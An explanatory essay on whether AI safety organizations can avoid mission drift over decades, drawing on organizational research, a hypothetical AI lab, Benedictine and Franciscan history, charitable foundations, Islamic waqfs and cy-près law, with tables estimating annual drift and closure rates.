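# Can AI safety organizations keep their missions stable over several decades?

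## What mission drift is and how it adds up over decades

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse the systems or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. A number of organizations exist largely for that purpose. Some build powerful AI themselves. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind, now part of Google, obtained safety promises from its parent company. The field also includes research non-profits and the philanthropic funders that pay for them. These organizations' goals concern the long-run effect of AI on humanity, so someone must still be pursuing them in 20 years, perhaps in 50. In the meantime, the organizations need money, face rivals, change leaders and answer to governments.

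Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's conduct away from its founding purpose, whether or not the stated purpose changes. Drift is separate from whether the organization survives. A foundation can keep its name and building for a century while funding things its founder would have refused to support, and a funder that gives everything away by a set date and then closes may never have drifted.

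A change in a mission's wording is also distinct from mission drift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) discusses Facebook, which replaced its aim of making the world more open and connected with one about building community after criticism over its handling of users' data. The new wording alone didn't show whether the company's conduct had changed. The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals from its "operative goals", the ends that its actual policies pursue. *Cui Bono?*, a study of public and private goals in non-profits, relies on the same distinction.

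Non-profits' activities often match their mission statements. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, followed 155 non-profits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1992 and compared the activities in each mission statement with those that managers reported. The match was close for culture and recreation (correlations of about 0.8) and loose for education (0.33). The true match may be weaker, because managers supplied both the mission statements and the activity reports, and the sample left out organizations that had closed.

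Grimes and colleagues define drift as a gap that outsiders see between what an organization does and what they consider central to it. This definition suits a study of reputation, but it leaves out a lab whose conduct has changed without anyone noticing. In their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) note that earlier researchers saw drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect, and worry about confusing it with deliberate strategic change. For the founders, the difference hardly matters, because their purpose is lost whether the board votes to abandon it or forgets it.

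Their reply also raises the harder problem that observers may have no fixed standard for measuring drift when an organization combines several missions. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic research may be neglecting its products or investing in them. An AI lab that aims both to build powerful systems and to make them safe has this ambiguity in its founding documents.

### Telling drift from legitimate revision

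An organization should sometimes change its founding plans. A revision to its goals or methods is legitimate if the founders' stated reasons, combined with new evidence, would support it.

A hypothetical safety lab's charter says that it will study how to control advanced AI and will not train frontier models, the most capable systems of their day. The founders argued that training such models speeds up a race between companies and that researchers can learn what they need from smaller ones. Eight years later, the lab starts training frontier models. Its directors point to experiments in which control methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and the big companies have refused to let the lab use theirs.

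The experiments refute the claim that small models are enough, but they don't lessen the worry about racing. The founders would probably have accepted one large model kept in-house for testing. The experiments give no reason to sell access to the model or match rivals' release dates. If the lab does those things too, that part of the change is drift, though the lab may announce it in the same press release as the large model.

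Budget growth makes it harder to judge whether the lab has drifted. Suppose it used to spend 70% of a $20 million budget on safety research and now spends 15% of $2 billion. Its safety spending has risen from $14 million to $300 million, even though the share has fallen sharply. The directors will cite the increase in spending, while critics will cite the smaller share. Neither figure is enough to decide, because the founders cared about the lab's total effect on risk, which includes how the other $1.7 billion affects the AI race.

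The test has weak points. Koch and colleagues quote Perrow's remark that official goals are "purposely vague", and vague reasons can support almost anything. The people who apply the test usually benefit from the answer they reach. They can also argue every year, whatever the evidence, that a less careful rival will do the work if the lab does not. The test is therefore useful only if outsiders can check the new evidence and the organization has said in advance what finding would make it turn back. An organization can also fail the test by changing nothing. If a lab kept to small models after learning that the results were worthless, it would be following its charter but no longer serving its founders' purpose.

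### How organizations drift

Jones (2007) concluded in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift* that commercial activity, the usually suspected cause of mission drift, is only one of several causes in non-profits and not the most threatening.

Funders can change an organization's mission without giving any orders. Their aims overlap only partly with the organization's. Managers learn which proposals win grants, write more of those, and hire people to carry them out, who then build careers in the new work. Koch and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 25% of respondents admitted altering priorities or goals to obtain a particular contribution. The true share may be higher, since some respondents may not have admitted it. They also cite research on programs for the blind, which shifted toward employable adults because donors found that group more appealing. Grimes and colleagues argue that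 plentiful money can also cause drift, because it encourages pet projects and loose experiments that can change the organization's core work.

A second route is what sociologists call goal displacement, in which an organization replaces its goal with something else, often the means to it. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits the idea to Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party, and adds that the new goals often serve employees. An organization needs some means of pursuing its goal, such as a party machine, an endowment or a large AI model, and full-time staff to work on it. Managers can easily measure progress on the means but not on the goal, and they promote people for what they can measure. If the two later conflict, most of the people deciding between them will have spent their careers working on the means.

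Choosing new staff and successors changes an organization even if nobody changes their mind. A lab with high pay and famous models attracts applicants who want those things, and some of them later choose the next directors. Suppose a board renews itself completely every five years, and each generation gives the founding purpose 90% of the weight the previous one did. After 30 years, or six generations, the weight is down to 53% of the original, though no single handover looked like a major change. Partner organizations also influence the mission. In the Minnesota data, the missions of an organization's partners predicted later changes in its own.

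Competition can reduce the profit a company gives up by acting responsibly, but only if its owners are willing to close it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) compares a "clean" way of producing with a cheaper "dirty" one that harms outsiders. Suppose the clean method costs $10 a unit and the dirty one $6. At a price of $12, staying clean sacrifices $4 a unit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the clean firm would do better to close, and its owners then give up only the $1 a unit that the dirty method would earn. However, Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may put survival first. The choice is harder when there are only two rivals, because if the clean firm loses the market to the dirty one, the harm occurs anyway and may be larger. Founders of AI labs who believe that careful people must stay at the frontier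 are in this position from the start.

Finally, somebody may take control of the organization. Insiders can do this by filling the board with allies, or by making themselves so hard to replace that the board can't use its powers in practice. A state can do it by expropriation, which means seizing the organization's assets or forcing their use for other purposes. Mechanisms that bind directors give little protection against a government that can change the law.

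### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for a process in which a company starts polluting even though most of its owners would have voted against it. In their example, a company can earn $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. Suppose most shareholders care enough about the damage to prefer the clean option. A bidder who cares only about money offers them $120 for the company and announces that anyone who holds out will receive less once the bid succeeds. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so each feels no responsibility for it and sells. The bidder then switches to the polluting method and keeps the difference. Boards that foresee such bids start polluting before one arrives. A well-meaning buyer won't reverse the change, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that will earn $100 once it is clean.

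Hart and Zingales concede that American law now blocks most takeovers of this kind. They think some drift persists because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize share value.

OpenAI and Anthropic both built structures to limit shareholders' influence over the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that these structures fail to protect against pressure from employees and suppliers who hold shares. A young AI company needs scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power. It cannot pay for them fully in cash, and banks rarely lend to start-ups, so it pays partly in shares. An engineer on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a steady employer, but an engineer whose shares might multiply in value has reason to prefer a riskier and more profitable course. A cloud supplier with a stake has the same incentive.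 The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Unlike ordinary investors, they can cripple the company by leaving or withdrawing their services, so a board cannot ignore them even if it is legally free to ignore shareholders. The chapter's main example is OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, in which directors dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days.

Legal form offers little protection against this pressure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose board must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Its directors may choose safety over profit, but the public cannot sue if they don't, and courts defer to directors' business judgment.

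The chapter considers two remedies. A company could tie share awards to safety results, but somebody must measure the results, and awards that vest after three years cannot reflect a danger that appears after ten. It could also sell cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This would make drift costly to the existing owners, but few investors want this kind of debt.

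The mechanism is plausible and explains why a board with no shareholders to fear gave way, which the older theory cannot. But the account relies heavily on one episode, and the chapter presents its description of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Employees may have backed their chief executive out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had blundered. The analysis also treats both labs as private companies. If such a lab lists on a stock exchange, it will have the dispersed shareholders of Hart and Zingales's model as well as the superstakeholders.

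### What an outsider can observe

Motives are hard to see, but some signs of drift are public or become public later. One is how an organization divides its budget, which for an AI lab includes how it splits staff and computing power between safety work and products. Another is broken commitments, which are better evidence when the promise included a date or a number, because an organization can reinterpret a vague promise without ever breaking it. Changes to an organization's documents are a third sign. They are worth reading line by line because a deleted charter clause can remove someone's right to object, while a rewritten slogan may mean nothing.

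Mission drift can also show in who appoints and removes the directors, who can remove the chief executive, and whether anyone has used these powers and had the decision stand. This sign can appear years before conduct changes, because an organization may keep behaving well after the people responsible for protecting its mission have lost the power to act, as long as behaving well requires little sacrifice.

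### The arithmetic of a small annual risk

Let h be the annual drift rate, the chance that an organization that has kept its mission so far loses it in a given year. If h stays constant, the chance of keeping the mission for n years is (1 − h)^n.

| Annual drift rate h | Mission kept after 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 0.74% | 86% | 80% | 69% |
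| 2% | 67% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |

An organization with a 2% risk of losing its mission each year has about a 45% chance of losing it within 30 years, though few boards would worry about a 2% annual risk. To have an 80% chance of keeping its mission for 30 years, it needs an annual risk of about 0.74%, at which roughly one in 135 such organizations would lose its mission each year. For the same chance over 50 years, the annual risk must be about 0.45%. A few people have published estimates of the annual rate for philanthropic funds, but AI labs are too young for anyone to estimate theirs from experience.

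A constant rate is a simplification, but a reasonable one for survival. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that the yearly risk of disappearing hardly depended on age. Half were gone after about a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. These figures don't measure whether a company kept its purpose, which it can lose long before it is delisted.

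The constant rate is too pessimistic for a mixed group of organizations. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows that a group's average risk falls over time even when no member's risk does, because the higher-risk members tend to leave first. In one of its examples, 80% of the group face a yearly risk of 6% and the rest face 1%, so the average starts at 5%. At a constant 5%, the table gives 21% remaining after 30 years and 8% after 50. In the mixed group, 27% remain after 30 years and 16% after 50.

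The same numbers can describe uncertainty about a single organization. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that if a risk is constant but its size is unknown, the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. But this confidence should grow slowly. Someone who gives a new lab a 20% chance of being the robust kind should raise that only to 30% after the lab has kept to its mission for ten years.

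In practice, the risk is also concentrated in particular events, such as a founder leaving, a huge investment or a government demand. If an organization has a 0.5% chance of losing its mission in each of 29 years and a 30% chance in one crisis year, it has a 61% chance of keeping its mission for all 30 years, about the same as with a steady risk of 1.7% a year. Without the crisis, the chance would be 86%.

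## Benedictine abbeys: a written rule, elected abbots and outside inspection

Benedictine monks live in self-governing abbeys under a short book of instructions that Benedict of Nursia wrote in Italy in the early sixth century. Their purpose is to seek God through a shared life of prayer, reading and work. Nobody can measure how well an abbey does this, and AI safety organizations have similar difficulty measuring progress toward their own goal. Abbeys also own land, run businesses and choose leaders, some of whom have been lazy or corrupt. Management scholars have therefore studied how the monks kept such leaders from ruining the abbeys.

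### How the safeguards work

*St. Benedict's Rule for Monasteries* (the Rule) sets the daily routine, forbids monks to own anything, even a pen, and leaves many details to the abbot, who heads the monastery. In *Back to the Future*, Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010) argue that the Rule has lasted because it states clear principles in flexible wording. Translators stayed close to the original, so monks who think their monastery has grown lax can still compare its practices with Benedict's text.

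New monks go through a long trial period. Under the Rule, a newcomer waits at the door for several days and then spends a year as a novice, during which the monks read him the whole Rule three times and remind him that he may leave. Today a candidate lives in the abbey for a few months, then spends a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows. The full members vote before he commits himself for life.

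Those members, who together form the chapter, also elect the abbot, traditionally for life. Some abbeys have recently limited the term to 12 years. Under life tenure, some abbots became too old to govern, and Mantienne, writing about the English abbey of St Albans, describes how communities dealt with them, sometimes by allowing them to resign. If a corrupt community elected an abbot who would tolerate its vices, Benedict wanted the local bishop or neighboring abbots to overrule the election.

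The Rule requires the abbot to hear the whole community, including its youngest members, before any important decision, but then lets him decide alone. Later constitutions gave the chapter binding votes on matters such as admitting members and large acquisitions. A smaller council, partly elected by the monks and partly appointed, advises the abbot, but its vote binds him in only a few cases.

A monk called the cellarer looks after the abbey's money and supplies. This separates handling the money from deciding how to use it, but under the Rule he may do nothing without the abbot's order. *What can the corporate world learn from the cellarer?* (Hiebl and Feldbauer-Durstmüller, 2014) is a study of an Austrian abbey in financial distress. Its cellarer was a conscientious steward, but he was torn between obedience to the abbot, the abbey's part in the local economy and his own conscience. Because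 a cellarer has sworn obedience, he can do little to stop an abbot from overspending, so that job falls to the chapter and to outsiders.

Every four or five years, monks from the abbey's congregation, the federation to which it belongs, inspect the abbey in a "visitation". IICSA's *Ampleforth and Downside (English Benedictine Congregation case study) Investigation Report*, from the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, describes the English version. The federation's president, himself an abbot, interviews the monks and important lay staff, reports to the whole community, and checks six months later whether it has made the changes he required. He seldom issues a formal order, and he can't run the abbey himself. Rome can also send its own visitors. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported on a visitation of this kind at Heiligenkreuz, a Cistercian abbey under the same Rule.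 The visitors' 2025 mandate covered the abbot's leadership and the handling of abuse allegations.

### Good and bad abbots at Engelberg

Inauen and colleagues classified the 49 abbots who led the Swiss abbey of Engelberg between 1120 and 2009 as good or bad, based on words such as "exemplary" or "incompetent" in their biographies. Good abbots served 19.4 years on average and bad ones 7.5. These averages imply that about 13 of the 49 were bad and together governed for roughly an eighth of the time.

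Bad abbots were also more likely to owe their position to outsiders. Among abbots whose election is documented, outside powers imposed or manipulated the choice of 7 of the 11 bad ones but only 3 of the 28 good ones. The monks' knowledge of a candidate seems to have been useful, since 7 of 10 bad abbots already had a poor or undistinguished record, compared with 2 of 31 good ones.

The chroniclers may have been harsher on abbots who lasted only a short time or whom the monks resented. Outsiders may have intervened mainly when the house was already in trouble. Even if the chroniclers' judgments are fair, removing a bad abbot was slow. Johann Strin squandered the abbey's fortune from 1442 to 1450. Johannes Kummer, who lived lavishly at the abbey's expense, left office in 1429 but was back two years later. An abbey that lives off its land can survive eight bad years, but an AI lab could release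 several generations of models in that time.

### How long the abbeys lasted

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted 604 years on average. The paper then excludes the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life had not yet formed. It also disregards temporary closures and treats an abbey that reopened after closing completely as a new foundation. These adjustments give 150 foundations with an average lifetime of 463 years.

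Of these, 25 still existed when the study appeared. Outside forces, mainly the Protestant Reformation and later state seizures, closed 79, and 6 closed voluntarily. The remaining 40, or 27%, failed for internal reasons. Mismanagement ended 20 of them, usually through some mix of debt, poor discipline and a shortage of recruits. Another 11 became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property. The last 9 had what the paper calls control failures, which include hostile takeovers.

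The annual rates are the number of closures divided by the total number of years the houses existed. The 150 houses lasted 463 years on average, for a total of about 69,400 house-years.

| Cause of closure | Houses closed | Annual rate | Chance over 50 years from this cause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal failure | 40 | 0.058% | 2.8% |
| Outside forces | 79 | 0.114% | 5.5% |
| Voluntary closure | 6 | 0.009% | 0.4% |
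| All causes | 125 | 0.18% | 8.6% |

An organization with a constant 0.45% risk of closing each year has an 80% chance of lasting 50 years. Even the abbeys' risk of closing for any reason was less than half that. But the calculation assumes that the risk was constant, that closures were independent, and that the paper assigns each closure to the right cause.

The risk of closure varied greatly over time. According to the closure dates in the paper's appendix, 48 of the 79 outside closures came in 1802 and 1803, when German rulers seized monastic property. Another 19 came between 1525 and 1563, during the Reformation and the peasant wars. Of the 68 abbeys open at the start of 1802, 58 had closed by the end of 1812. Eight of the ten survivors were in Switzerland, so location probably mattered more than the quality of an abbot or the last visitation. An average over a thousand years hides the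 difference between an abbey that opened in 1620, which had good prospects for its first 50 years, and one that opened in 1780, which had very poor prospects.

The causes of closure are also debatable. Rost and colleagues concede that the abbeys' wealth or poor reputation may have helped to provoke the closures they classify as external. *The Fate of Monastic Libraries* cites a historian's judgment that most German monasteries were largely sound around 1803, whereas very many were not on the eve of the Reformation. The internal rate is small under either reclassification. It rises to 0.085% a year if the 19 closures of the Reformation period count as internal, and falls to 0.045% if the 9 control failures count as external because a bishop or rival house took over.

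The cut-off at 1000 is a bigger problem for applying these figures to AI labs. It excludes 14 abbeys that had ended by 1027, several because they became collegiate churches and others because a bishop or another abbey took them over. Most of the years in the data therefore come from a mature order with an established way of life, and no AI organization has anything comparable.

### Surviving without keeping the Rule

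The data show whether a house closed, but contain little information about whether its monks kept the Rule while it was open. The closest measure of mission drift is the 11 houses that became collegiate churches. The monks of Ellwangen made this change in 1460, and the institution continued for another 342 years, so a study of survival alone would have counted it as a success. Houses that drifted but kept their legal form don't appear as failures, so the true annual drift rate must be higher than the rate of internal closure, by an unknown amount.

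An abbey can also keep its Rule but run out of monks. Beuron, one of the 25 survivors, once had as many as 300. Der Spiegel's *Germany's Vanishing Monasteries* (2019) reported that it had 39, with an average age of 68, and that its abbot expected it to last about another 30 years. Pater Alkuin's *Dramatic abbey closures. More to come* (2026) cites the sociologist Isabelle Jonveaux's finding that 21% of men's contemplative monasteries closed over the past twenty years. That is about 1.2% a year, more than six times the historical rate in the table, though the two rates cover different groups of monasteries.

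The most serious evidence against the safeguards comes from England, where children were sexually abused for decades at the schools attached to Ampleforth and Downside, two abbeys subject to regular visitation. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse counted ten men, mostly monks, with convictions or cautions for sexual offences involving children or pornography, and thought the true scale of abuse was much greater. Abbots moved suspected monks elsewhere to avoid scandal, and monks withheld information from the authorities. The visitors depended on people telling them about failures, and the federation had no authority over the schools. The loyalty that can hold a community to its Rule can also lead its members to protect one another from outsiders. Since 2013, the federation's president has had to commission an independent report on child protection at each monastery he visits.

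What visitors look at may matter too. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* compares about a hundred Catholic communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Communities without scandals relied more on shared values and on how members lived and worked, while those with scandals focused more on business matters. This is a correlation, and a scandal may have changed how a community answered the survey.

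### Laxity and reform

Monks repeatedly relaxed their observance of the Rule and then returned to it. Hard work and a ban on private spending made many abbeys rich, and later monks were tempted to use the wealth to live comfortably. The abbey of Cluny, founded in 910, led a reform of monastic life and became wealthy and powerful itself. In 1098, monks who wanted to follow the Rule more strictly founded a new monastery at Cîteaux, which gave the Cistercians their name. The Cistercians also grew rich, and in the seventeenth century the abbey of La Trappe became a center of another strict reform.

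Reformers had the text of the Rule and often used it to found new houses, so the original purpose could survive in the movement as a whole after particular abbeys had lost it. The Rule also made it possible to restart a closed abbey. Frauenzell in Bavaria closed in 1522 after mismanagement and breaches of the Rule, reopened in 1582, and lasted until the seizures of 1803. But a revival after 60 years would come too late for a founder who cares about the next 30. Bad periods also tended to persist. At Engelberg, several of the worst abbots governed in the same century, and Inauen and colleagues suggest that one poor abbot made another more likely.

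### The Franciscan dispute over poverty

The Franciscans had a more demanding rule and a worse conflict over it. Francis of Assisi and a few companions began preaching in Italy around 1209 and owned nothing, even in common. His rule of 1223 forbade the friars to accept money. Shortly before his death in 1226, he wrote a Testament telling them not to add interpretations to the rule. By then the order had thousands of members, who needed houses, churches and books. In 1230, Pope Gregory IX decided that the Testament wasn't binding and that outsiders could hold money for the friars' needs. In 1245, Innocent IV declared that the papacy owned most of the goods the friars used, which let them live in large buildings without owning them.

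A minority called the Spirituals objected that poverty meant using little as well as owning nothing. Pope John XXII ordered them to obey their superiors, and four who refused were condemned by inquisitors and burned at Marseille in 1318. In 1323, he declared it heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. The order formally split in 1517, after almost three centuries of argument.

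Benedict's Rule bars individual monks from owning property but lets the abbey own it, so an abbey could grow without breaking the Rule. Francis had forbidden the property that a large order needed. It is hard to say whether the popes' changes to his rule were drift or legitimate revision. Francis wanted his friars to preach, and houses and books helped them do it, but he had also tried to rule out reinterpretation. He failed because the popes had the final word on what the text required. An AI lab is closer to the friars' position than to the monks' if it was founded to avoid a race and then decides that its research needs frontier models and billions of dollars.

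### What a safety organization could copy

A lab could adopt the abbeys' slow admission without requiring vows. It could hire people on trial, ask colleagues who have worked with them whether to keep them, and reserve votes on its mission for long-serving staff. Fast growth makes this difficult. If a lab doubles its staff every year, people with at least five years' service make up at most 3% of the total, so either that small group controls the votes or newcomers do.

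An organization could also elect its head for a fixed term and give the electors a practical way to remove that person. Monks don't own shares in their abbey, but shares give a company's employees a reason to favor profit, so an AI company would have to give the vote to people without a financial stake. The Engelberg evidence supports choosing electors who know the candidates well, which makes a distant board a poor substitute.

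Peer inspection looks like the easiest safeguard to copy. Researchers from other safety organizations could interview all the staff every year, report to everyone, and return after six months. They would understand the work well enough to notice evasions. However, they might also want to protect the field's reputation, and commercial rivals would be reluctant to share their records. Given what happened at Ampleforth and Downside, relying on peers alone would be unwise. The inspectors should include people from outside the field who have access to documents and whom staff can contact confidentially.

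Lifelong vows and the ban on private wealth are much harder to reproduce. A monk's training has little value elsewhere and he owns nothing, so he has strong reasons to stay and argue over how the house is run. An AI researcher can join a rival for more money. A non-profit could cap salaries and refuse to issue shares, but a frontier lab that did so would probably lose many of the engineers it needs. Founders might not want lifelong commitment anyway. *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) warns that close communities are prone to groupthink and abuse of power, and that people who can't leave may become discouraged.

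## Charitable foundations and trusts after their founders die

A charitable foundation depends on an endowment, which is invested to pay for its grants, and on a few trustees or directors who decide where the grants go. On a self-perpetuating board, they also choose their successors. If a founder leaves $1 billion and the board spends 5% a year, the foundation can give away about $50 million annually without raising money. It doesn't have to please funders, which removes one common cause of mission drift.

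An endowment protects a charity's income but doesn't improve the judgment of the people who spend it. A charity that raises money every year loses some of it when donors think it has strayed from its mission, but the trustees of an endowment don't face that loss. While the founder is alive, he or she may still object to the trustees' decisions. After the founder dies, only a document remains to guide them, and somebody has to interpret it and somebody else has to be willing and able to enforce it.

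### What changes when the last donor dies

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, measured how American private foundations change after their last living donor dies. A private foundation gets its money from a few people, and the law requires it to spend about 5% of its investment assets each year on grants and running costs.

The main data come from a directory of large foundations, published roughly every three years, which lists each foundation's donors and whether they are still alive. The data include 29,000 yearly records from about 6,200 foundations between 1960 and 1998. Galle compared each foundation before and after its last living donor died, adjusting for the foundation's age and assets, the year, and trends in its state. The timing of a death is close to random, and a foundation's size or professionalism changes slowly, so a sudden jump after the death is probably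 related to the donor's absence.

Overhead rose by about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 21%. The calculation divides administrative costs by total spending, though the abstract describes overhead as those costs relative to grants. Administrative costs averaged 16.5% of spending, so the rise is about two percentage points. The payout rate, the share of assets spent each year, fell by about 7%, or 0.6 points from an average of 9.1%. It then kept falling toward the legal minimum, but Galle doesn't claim that the death caused the later decline.

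Galle attributes both changes to "agency costs", the losses that arise when managers pursue their own comfort and security instead of the donor's wishes. Another possible explanation is that the donor had worked for free and the foundation had to hire a replacement. Galle checked this in two ways. Overhead also rose at foundations that were already paying their officers, and going from two living donors to one had no statistically significant effect, even though the foundation loses one donor's free labor in that case too. The second result is weak evidence because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one. A third possible explanation is that some donors wanted their heirs to draw salaries from the foundation.

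The payout result is less secure than the overhead result. In a smaller sample with more financial controls, the overhead effect nearly doubled, to 23%, but the payout effect was no longer statistically significant. Donors also seem to spend faster shortly before they die, which makes the later drop look steeper.

Neither number measures whether the grants still serve the founder's purpose. Galle argues that if managers depart from donors' wishes on matters visible in public tax returns, they probably depart further in choosing causes, which is harder to check. That is plausible, but the study has no data on it, and a trustee who spends heavily on travel might still fund exactly the research the founder wanted.

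### The Ford Foundation: a broad purpose and free successors

Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed spending for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", which excludes very little. Edsel and his father Henry, the company's founder, later left the foundation most of their shares, largely because estate tax might otherwise have forced the family to sell control. The foundation ended up with close to 90% of the company's stock, all of it non-voting.

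Edsel Ford died in 1943 and his father, Henry, in 1947. Until then, the Ford Foundation had mostly supported Michigan institutions such as the Henry Ford Hospital. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, now chaired the board of the foundation, which was about to become the largest in the world. The trustees asked a committee led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither how to use the money. In 1949 it recommended work on peace, democracy, the economy, education and human behavior, and the trustees agreed.

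The Ford Foundation began selling its Ford Motor Company shares in 1956 and finished by 1974. The sales diversified its investments and cut its remaining business tie to the family. Under McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who became president in 1966, the foundation paid for civil rights litigation, voter registration and an experiment in community control of New York schools that led to a citywide teachers' strike. Henry Ford II left the board at the end of 1976. In his resignation letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work showed little recognition of that fact.

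This letter is weaker evidence of mission drift than conservative critics have suggested in treating it as the classic example. The founders left almost no reasons against which anyone could judge the later grants, so the test for legitimate revision gives no answer here. The elder Henry Ford distrusted organized charity and might have disliked Gaither's program as much as Bundy's. His grandson had backed the Gaither report, so he was objecting to the results of a direction he had helped set.

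The Ford Foundation shows how little power a founder's family may have over a board that picks its own members. Henry Ford II served on the board for more than 30 years, but by the end he had one vote and no legal grounds for complaint, because the foundation had not broken its charter. The founders of an AI organization whose charter promises only to benefit humanity would be in the same position.

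### The Islamic waqf: a fixed purpose and bound successors

Under Islamic law, a property owner could found a waqf by permanently dedicating land or buildings to a particular service, such as a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. The founder set out the terms in a deed, and a caretaker collected the rents and spent them as the deed required.

In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, the economist Timur Kuran explains the waqf as a bargain in which property owners provided social services in return for economic security. Rulers could seize ordinary private wealth fairly easily, but they hesitated to touch waqf property because people regarded it as sacred. The founder could also draw an income as caretaker and pass the post to a relative.

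In principle, the caretaker of a waqf had to follow its deed to the letter. Suppose a merchant leaves the rents of twenty shops to run an inn for caravans, and a century later the trade route moves. The inn stands empty, but the caretaker can't turn it into a school or pool the rents with a neighboring waqf to build a road. *Waqf Corruption and Its Degradation of Civic Life* (Kuran 2023) concludes that every waqf that kept to its deed eventually became dysfunctional, because conditions changed in ways the founder had not anticipated. *Islamic Economic Institutions* (Kuran 2018) adds that waqfs locked capital into inefficient uses, whereas a corporation can adapt more easily.

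Many caretakers departed from the founders' deeds. Some waqfs stayed useful because a judge could allow a change by ruling that the founder would have authorized it. But caretakers also evaded the rules, and Kuran argues that the system lost legitimacy as a result. That was dangerous because waqfs relied on people's respect to protect them from rulers.

The Ottoman government created a ministry in 1826 to take control of waqf revenues. *Financing Kindness as a Society* dates the wider takeover by new nation-states from about the middle of the century and notes that some of them deliberately destroyed the institution. Organizations called waqfs still exist in the Middle East, but Kuran (2023) describes them in *The Islamic Waqf's Long Civic Shadow* as self-governing charitable corporations.

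Rigidity was probably not the only reason for the seizures. Reforming governments wanted the revenue, and they would have wanted it from well-run waqfs too. *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf*, a comparison of the family waqf with the Anglo-American trust, attributes the waqf's decline to inflexible doctrine and a lack of adequate courts, but also to governments' fear of rival centers of power. A founder who copies the waqf's strict terms should therefore expect them to go out of date and to fail to stop a state that no longer respects them.

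### How courts change a purpose, and who can ask them to

English and American courts can alter an outdated charitable purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The trustees usually have to show that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Many American states now also accept wastefulness as a ground. The court then asks whether the donor had a general charitable aim or cared only about the one project, and many states presume a general aim. If the court finds a general aim, it picks a new purpose close to the old one.

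Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before the courts had settled his will, so in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court redirected the fund to another cause he would have cared about, educating formerly enslaved people in the South.

Courts are much less willing to replace a purpose that can still be carried out just because a better one exists. Beryl Buck left shares worth roughly $10 million for charity in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. After an oil company takeover, the shares were worth more than $250 million. The trustee asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California court refused, because spending all of it in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable, even if spending some elsewhere would have done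 more good.

This threshold protects founders from trustees who disagree with their purposes, but it also blocks some revisions that founders would have welcomed. Suppose a donor endows research into one method of controlling AI, and later experiments show that another method works far better. The trustees could still fund the old method, so a court might not let them switch. The donor can avoid this by naming the goal as the purpose and describing the method only as the current plan.

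These rules matter only if somebody can sue to enforce them. Galle notes that American law bars most donors from suing and leaves enforcement to state attorneys general. Members of the public who benefit from a charity usually can't sue either. A fellow trustee can, but trustees who choose one another rarely do. An attorney general has many other duties and may act for political reasons, or not at all. In earlier research, Galle found that overhead and executive pay fell by 5–10% on average when states gave donors the right to sue, though other parts of the same laws may have contributed.

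A founder can specify that the money will pass to a second charity if the first abandons its purpose. The second charity then has a financial reason to monitor the first, and also to find fault with it.

### Estimates of the annual risk

Donors who plan to give decades from now need an estimate of the chance that their money won't be used as they intended. Most of the published estimates come from the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good with their money and careers. The estimates cover very different kinds of loss. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) makes the main theoretical case for investing first and giving later. The 0.5% in the table is a tentative figure that Trammell gave in an interview. The two highest rates come from *Empirical data on value drift*, a 2018 tally of one effective altruist's contacts.

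| What the donor loses | Annual rate | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, through a nationwide seizure | 0.05% | Russia and China, out of 23 countries from 1900 to 2018, weighted by market size |
| Investments, through any complete seizure | 0.1% | The figure above, doubled as a guess to cover seizures from particular owners |
| A long-lived institution, through seizure or drift | 0.5% | Trammell's quick look at institutions from the past thousand years |
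| A committed donor's fund, through drift | 2% | A guess that trustees and legal commitments greatly reduce the rate of about 10% for individuals |
| A non-profit, through closure for any reason | About 4% | The rate at which American non-profits cease to exist |
| A very committed individual's support | 11% | 7 of 16 people over five years |
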